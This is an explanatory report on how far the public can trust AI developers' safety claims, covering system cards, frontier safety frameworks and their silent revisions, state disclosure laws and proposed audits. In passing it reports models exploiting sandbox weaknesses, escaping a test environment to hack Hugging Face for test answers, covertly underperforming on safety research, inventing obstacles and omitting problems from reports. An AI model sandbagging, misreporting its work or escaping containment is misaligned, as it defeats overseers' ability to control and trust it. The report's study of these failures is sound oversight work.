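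Risk reports do have one advantage, which is that they set out an argument people can challenge. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case for low misalignment risk rests on eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities they could use without the company noticing. Others concern misalignment that testing has not revealed and the measures that would limit the damage. A critic can identify the claim she doubts and explain why, which is much harder when she is given only a rating. The report also lists its limitations, including the possibility that the first claim is wrong.

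Its public version is incomplete, however. In an earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed some text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. The full text went to an internal team assigned to stress-test the argument. Such a team can catch mistakes, but its members work for the company whose claims they are testing, so for a public reader their approval is part of the self-attestation.

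### When developers publish damaging results

Developers also report findings that make their products look bad. In its September card, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure. During testing by an outside partner, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside it. Anthropic reported this incident even though it rated the severity as low.

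OpenAI has made similar admissions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises the company for acknowledging that its next model had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the same card, OpenAI disclosed that the new models more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work.

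*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research had noticed it abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve AI capabilities, but about 10% when it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, but did not find the exact cause.

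This finding qualifies OpenAI's September system card, which described Astra as better aligned than Sol and reported that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra could underperform without being detected, but based this mainly on tests in which researchers had told it to evade monitoring. In the November study, Astra underperformed without such an instruction, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The September results may all have been accurate, but they did not include a test that would have revealed this problem.

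Outsiders with access to the model could have run the same comparison, but OpenAI's staff had more reason to think of it because they had seen the odd behaviour in their own work. An audit of only the published results would probably have missed the behaviour. Developers are the most likely to notice some kinds of failure, so a system that discourages voluntary disclosure could leave everyone less informed.

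When a company admits a fault in a system card, the admission deserves more trust than a favourable claim, as does an author's statement that an experiment wasn't blinded. But such admissions don't show how many bad results the company withheld, and it might publish several tolerable faults while withholding a worse one. Even a company that admits faults may be wrong in its favourable judgements, because its tests may have missed something.

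Disclosure can also have consequences within days. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Mythos 5 card revealed a safeguard that Anthropic had hidden from users, and the company reversed course within 48 hours after criticism. Users benefited because the company had documented something they might never have discovered. But a developer that published no card would have avoided the criticism.

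## Frontier safety frameworks and how their commitments change

In a frontier safety framework, a developer typically promises to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Outsiders can check such a promise only if it is specific enough to break and still in force when the condition is met.

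### One threshold and its consequence

A model reaches one threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Google then recommends protecting the model's weights at Security level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from accessing them alone. The worry is that someone who stole the model could use it to build more powerful ones. Before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work, the company must also decide that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

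To prove that Google had broken this promise, an outsider would have to show that progress had accelerated "substantially", that the model was responsible, and that the weights lacked the recommended protection. Even that might not be enough, since the framework lets Google decide that weaker security is adequate (for example, because other companies apply the same security to similar models) or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google makes all of these judgements itself.

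### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries with long experience of severe risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher assigned the initial scores for each topic, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

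| Area | Best developer | Median | Score for combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The last column suggests that most developers could promise much more than they do, since at least one competitor has already made each promise it combines. But 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading. Such companies may find ambitious promises easy to make because their models are less likely to trigger them.

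No developer committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and nine of the twelve scored zero on this. None scored above 22% on defining how much risk it would accept, mostly because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what they meant. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Developers tended to describe research they were doing instead of safeguards they would apply.

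The frameworks also contained little about outside verification. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to check that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25%. For safeguards against misuse, the highest scorers were OpenAI and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, also with 25%. Both left outside checks to their own discretion. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report.

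Promises of compliance audits were somewhat more common. G42 committed to annual external audits. Anthropic promised a review roughly every year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether its conclusions were right.

These scores measure what developers put in one document. A company could score well for thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promises it does not keep. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, while another assessment, which also considered research and model cards, gave it 5%. Google DeepMind scored 20% in both. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third, but the reasoning for every score is published, so readers can look for favouritism.

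By July 2026, six of the twelve developers had replaced the version that the researchers scored.

### Changes that developers do not identify

Developers usually publish an account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change these accounts reveal, following 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. It counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

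Some accounts pass this test. Meta's framework used to rule out releasing a model that posed a high risk, but now allows release with safeguards. Meta states in its changelog that the measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Other accounts identify a change only partly. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become less frequent. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. This change is not among the 12 items in its changelog.

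The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Partly identified changes count as unidentified under the strict reading and as identified under the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Identified | Partly identified | Not identified | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
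| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% |

The lenient rate for all eight is 30%. The other four revisions were xAI's and came with no account, so Zhu left their 88 material changes out of both rates. Counting those changes as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

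The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. An account that describes a whole section's changes in one sentence looks worse if the section contains ten commitments than if it contains two. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### How Google DeepMind's threshold lost its number

The research-acceleration threshold was more specific before September 2025, when Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework.

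| Part of the threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has done | It "can" accelerate AI development or has done so | It has done so |
| How much faster progress must be | "Substantially", with "2x" as an example | "Substantially" |
| Compared with what | Rates in 2020–2024 | "Historical rates" |

Suppose that AI progress runs at 1.7 times the 2020–2024 rate in 2025 and 2026, and at twice the 2020–2024 rate in 2027. Under the old wording, progress in 2027 exactly matches the example of a substantial acceleration. Under the new wording, Google could take the previous two years as the historical rate, which would make progress in 2027 only about 18% faster. Google could then reasonably conclude that the model had not reached the threshold. The old figure was only an example and did not commit Google to a precise cut-off, but critics could cite it.

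The new wording also drops "can", so a model that could greatly accelerate research now meets the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, rather than before anyone uses it for that purpose. Google also uses "alert thresholds" to flag when a model is getting close, but the framework gives no values for them.

The company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), said that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats. Zhu counts this change as partly identified because the announcement mentions the definitions but not that this one became vaguer. A reader would probably have assumed it became more precise. Version 3.1, from April 2026, kept the new wording.

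Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a number on a similar threshold, "double the rate of progress", which it defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress seen without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling. That leaves room for argument, but outsiders at least have a figure to compare with their own estimates. Anthropic still revised its threshold for automated research in both June and July 2026, according to the changelog of a companion document that Zhu reproduces.

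### Whether commitments are getting weaker

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. When a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

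Neither figure includes the 173 commitments that developers added. With those included, weakenings, removals and relocations make up slightly less than half of all material changes. The frameworks gained many commitments, but most changes to existing commitments loosened them. The study does not measure how important each commitment is, so it cannot show whether a framework became weaker overall.

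Google DeepMind's latest revision is an exception to the general pattern, with ten changes that strengthen the framework and six that weaken it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organisation GovAI calls the revision a meaningful improvement, mainly because it introduced thresholds for less extreme risks and raised the security standard for misuse risks. The reviewer also found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

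Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict reading, their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings, removals and relocations, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's account of its latest revision fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

The gap nearly disappears under the lenient reading, at 33% against 30%. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a change whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger, but they were less likely to make clear that it had become weaker. The evidence for this difference is fairly thin, because the eight accounts covered only 54 strengthenings, and four of the revisions had four or fewer each.

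### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model first coded all 710 entries, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. Zhu accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. Three more runs of the model gave at least some different codes for 249 entries, so Zhu examined those again.

This second look lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. It is evidently hard to judge whether an account partly identifies a change or misses it altogether, so the 30% is much less reliable than the 64%.

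Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the account identified a change was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was identified or only partly identified. The strict rates for the sample were still similar, at 52% and 55% for the models and 58% for Zhu.

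No second person coded the documents independently, and Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled the disputes and had a hypothesis to test. The models all came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Related models may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the codes are right. Zhu has published the documents and codes, so other researchers could check the codes by having several people code a sample without seeing the existing answers.

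An unidentified change is not evidence that the developer meant to hide it. Changelog writers may describe a revision by theme and overlook individual commitments, or may prefer to write about what is new. It is also unclear whether 64% is unusually high, because there is no comparison with other kinds of regulated documents.

### Why developers loosen their promises

Anthropic gave the fullest explanation in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic (2026) argued that it is often unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, because models pass the quick tests and a more powerful model is out before the slower tests finish. It added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later thresholds would require. On the last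 point, it cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Competition is the other main reason. An executive defended the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly considers some safeguards much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them.

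These arguments may be correct, but they make the promises less informative. Outsiders learn most from a promise to pause when pausing would go against the company's interests, since a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others carry on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore removed the promise before outsiders could see whether the company would keep it in that situation.

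Leaving a promise in the policy that Anthropic no longer expected to keep would have been worse, though. Anthropic also says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to delay development in one situation, when it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

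Developers had warned that their frameworks would change. Google DeepMind (2024) called its first version exploratory and expected it to "evolve significantly". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that the company always had the right to revise its policy, although people could easily think it had bound itself.

### What a marked-up comparison adds

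A redline is a copy of the new version with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic has published one for five of the eight revisions that Zhu lists. Zhu examined the redline for version 3.1, which shows all five of that version's material changes. Under the strict reading, the changelog and version history alone identify only three of them.

Readers still have to interpret a redline. The one for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, six of them editorial, and neither it nor the changelog shows whether two of the five material changes made the policy stricter or looser. A redline is also less useful when a developer rewrites the whole document, because nearly everything is marked. Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its written account was long but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change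 and state whether it makes the policy stricter or looser, which neither California nor the EU requires.

Anyone who has both versions can make a redline with ordinary software, so keeping old versions available matters most. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable ones to only those that exceed them. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the companion document whose changelog records the revised research threshold, so readers can't check that changelog against the texts.

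Much like a trial registry, a complete redline lets readers see how the current commitment differs from the original. It does not show whether the developer complied with either version.

### Promises kept and broken

Few broken commitments have been documented, and most are promises to publish something, because outsiders can easily see when a document is missing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Six of them had not done so by the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. This is the clearest breach because identifying it requires no judgement about a model's abilities.

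xAI's late model card for Grok 4 also went against a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues, although the framework was still a draft when the model came out in July 2025. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. Someone who compared Grok 4 only with the final framework would never learn that the model had crossed a line the company had drawn a few months earlier.

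Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card looks similar, but when Stelling and colleagues later scored the company's framework, they found no commitment to publish such cards. Counting breaches would reward vague frameworks, because a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can breach.

Anthropic has kept at least one promise that outsiders can check. In February 2026 it committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and it published one that month and another in August.

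Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a more important case, and harder to confirm. Its policy required these stronger safeguards for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it activated them in May 2025 and has kept improving them. Users can see that its models block some questions about biology, but they can't inspect the measures against theft of the model weights. The company also put a new version of the policy into effect that month, so anyone checking whether it kept its promise would need to compare the safeguards with both versions.

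## Laws on missing and false safety disclosures

A law can require developers to make safety statements, punish false ones, protect employees who contradict them, or require someone to check them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does the first three. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds a mandatory annual audit from 2028. The EU combines binding law with a voluntary code of practice.

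### What developers have to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights. They are also legally required to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

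Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its system card. Doing this now would be risky, although a company might argue that an "experimental" release falls under the law's exception for models shared mainly for evaluation.

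The required topics are narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision, or loss of control. The law leaves the level of detail largely to the developer. For example, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" using third parties, but the company doesn't have to use any.

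Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The requirement covers models that the public may not know exist, but the summaries are confidential.

New York's amended law uses the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same basic facts for the transparency report. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, describes its ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in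 California.

Illinois requires similar frameworks and reports, but its requirements take effect in stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a state disclosure requirement and whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later.

### When a statement is false or misleading

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the ban includes misleading statements, it could apply to a system card that accurately reports several reassuring tests but leaves out an alarming one, an omission that a reporting checklist would not catch.

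The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith, provided they were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a claim but had no reasonable basis for it could therefore still be liable. Proving this would usually require internal documents. The law has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up.

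New York has a similar ban. Morrison Foerster notes that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Employees who contradict the company

Employees can supply the internal evidence that a false-statement case needs. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

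Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

California's new rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a false claim has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. According to the California State Assembly analysis, contractors lost their protection during drafting, which could matter for outside testers. The new rules also don't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. Illinois's law also protects whistleblowers and creates confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

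### Who checks

Nobody routinely checks disclosures under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York has gone a little further by creating an office that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will help pay to administer their disclosures.

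Illinois is the first state to require a check. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

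State legislators disagreed about who should be allowed to do the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, as complaining that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Amendments then clarified who qualifies and what an audit must include. A representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That is a fair concern when frameworks contain words such as "substantially" and "acceptable", but it is also a reason to write clearer ones.

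### The EU's code of practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets binding rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

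Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a model report that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable and describes their tests and safeguards. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator may therefore learn much more than California's does, while the public learns less. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

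The Act lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or refuses it access to a model for evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, these powers began in August 2026.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage by the model. OpenAI's framework calls for these safeguards when a model is rated "High", and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company had given that rating for cybersecurity risk.

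*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

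A court could settle what the framework means by reading it, but it would be harder to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the new model met OpenAI's definition.

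OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but publishing it in the system card for the model it exempted was poor practice, because readers of the framework could not have known beforehand that the company would read the commitment so narrowly. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

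### An incident that developers did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual cyber safeguards off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

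SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft, alteration or unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
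| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text is less clear. It excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing a model's ability to hack. Even if the exclusion does not apply, escaping is not necessarily deception, and an investigator would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

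OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law is narrow partly by choice. The California State Assembly analysis records an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack.

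In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company had supported the law only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web. Its proposal would still fix a real problem, because when reporting is voluntary, outsiders can't tell a company that has had no dangerous escapes from one that hasn't reported them.

### Lawsuits under older laws

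State officials have pursued OpenAI mainly through general laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve records of the attack, protect whistleblowers and stop the hacking tests until it could show it could run them safely. They cited possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53.

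The case is largely about self-attestation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while not following its own internal policies. His office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned that figure through an investigation that followed a single attack detected by another company.

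Bonta's office says that even with subpoenas, it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that the company has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other companies having the same problem would not make OpenAI's assurances true, but no court has yet ruled on whether those assurances were misleading.

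Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT under a deceptive-practices law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and added claims such as fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a November suit by private groups that aims to halt further development at five companies. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, not private groups.

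### Whether disclosure duties are enough

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the case for SB 53's approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be obsolete, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure duties produce evidence in the meantime and leave the choice of safeguards to companies, which have most of the expertise. The duties are also fairly easy to meet, since the largest developers already published frameworks and system cards. A lie in one of these documents can now lead to a lawsuit.

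Critics reply that the law rewards vagueness. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that companies basically have to adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. A company can also lower its legal risk by promising less, and developers have often loosened their commitments anyway. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether penalties for false statements would make developers say less about catastrophic risk. One argued that the penalties do more good than harm as long as developers are required to give enough detail. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but it sets no minimum level of detail comparable to the STREAM standard for biology tests.

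The threat of a penalty also deters false claims only if someone is likely to discover them and act on them. Bonta has been more willing to sue than the FDA, which has barely enforced the requirement to post trial results, but he sued after a highly visible attack on another company. A misleading sentence about a biology test would not leave such visible evidence. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

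Congress could replace parts of this system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would override some state laws, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

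Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Licensing could slow testing and exclude capable researchers while the field is still small. But without a licence or some other test of competence and independence, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator and present its approval as outside verification, much as Curran feared in Illinois.

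## Third-party audits of AI developers' safety claims

Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, but legislators and industry still disagree about what the auditors should judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require access to non-public information.

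Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in the same month, on the principle that companies should not assess their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor. Several of his co-authors, however, have a stake in mandatory audits because they work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win business from them.

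### What an auditor would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out wider changes, such as AI's effect on the economy.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer's overall risk. A company runs many models at once, and the public one may pose the least risk. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, scored higher on a test of AI research ability than the model the company was selling. A model can also become riskier after an audit if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. And strong protections on a public product are little evidence that the model's weights are safe from theft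 on an internal server.

Auditors would look at the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, so if hardware records show that a company's chips did far more than its declared models required, it may have trained a model it didn't declare. Auditors would also read incident reports and meeting notes and interview staff to see whether the company follows its written policies.

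### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company and therefore how much confidence the audit deserves. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust |
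|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of logs and training data, records of computing and decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
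| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
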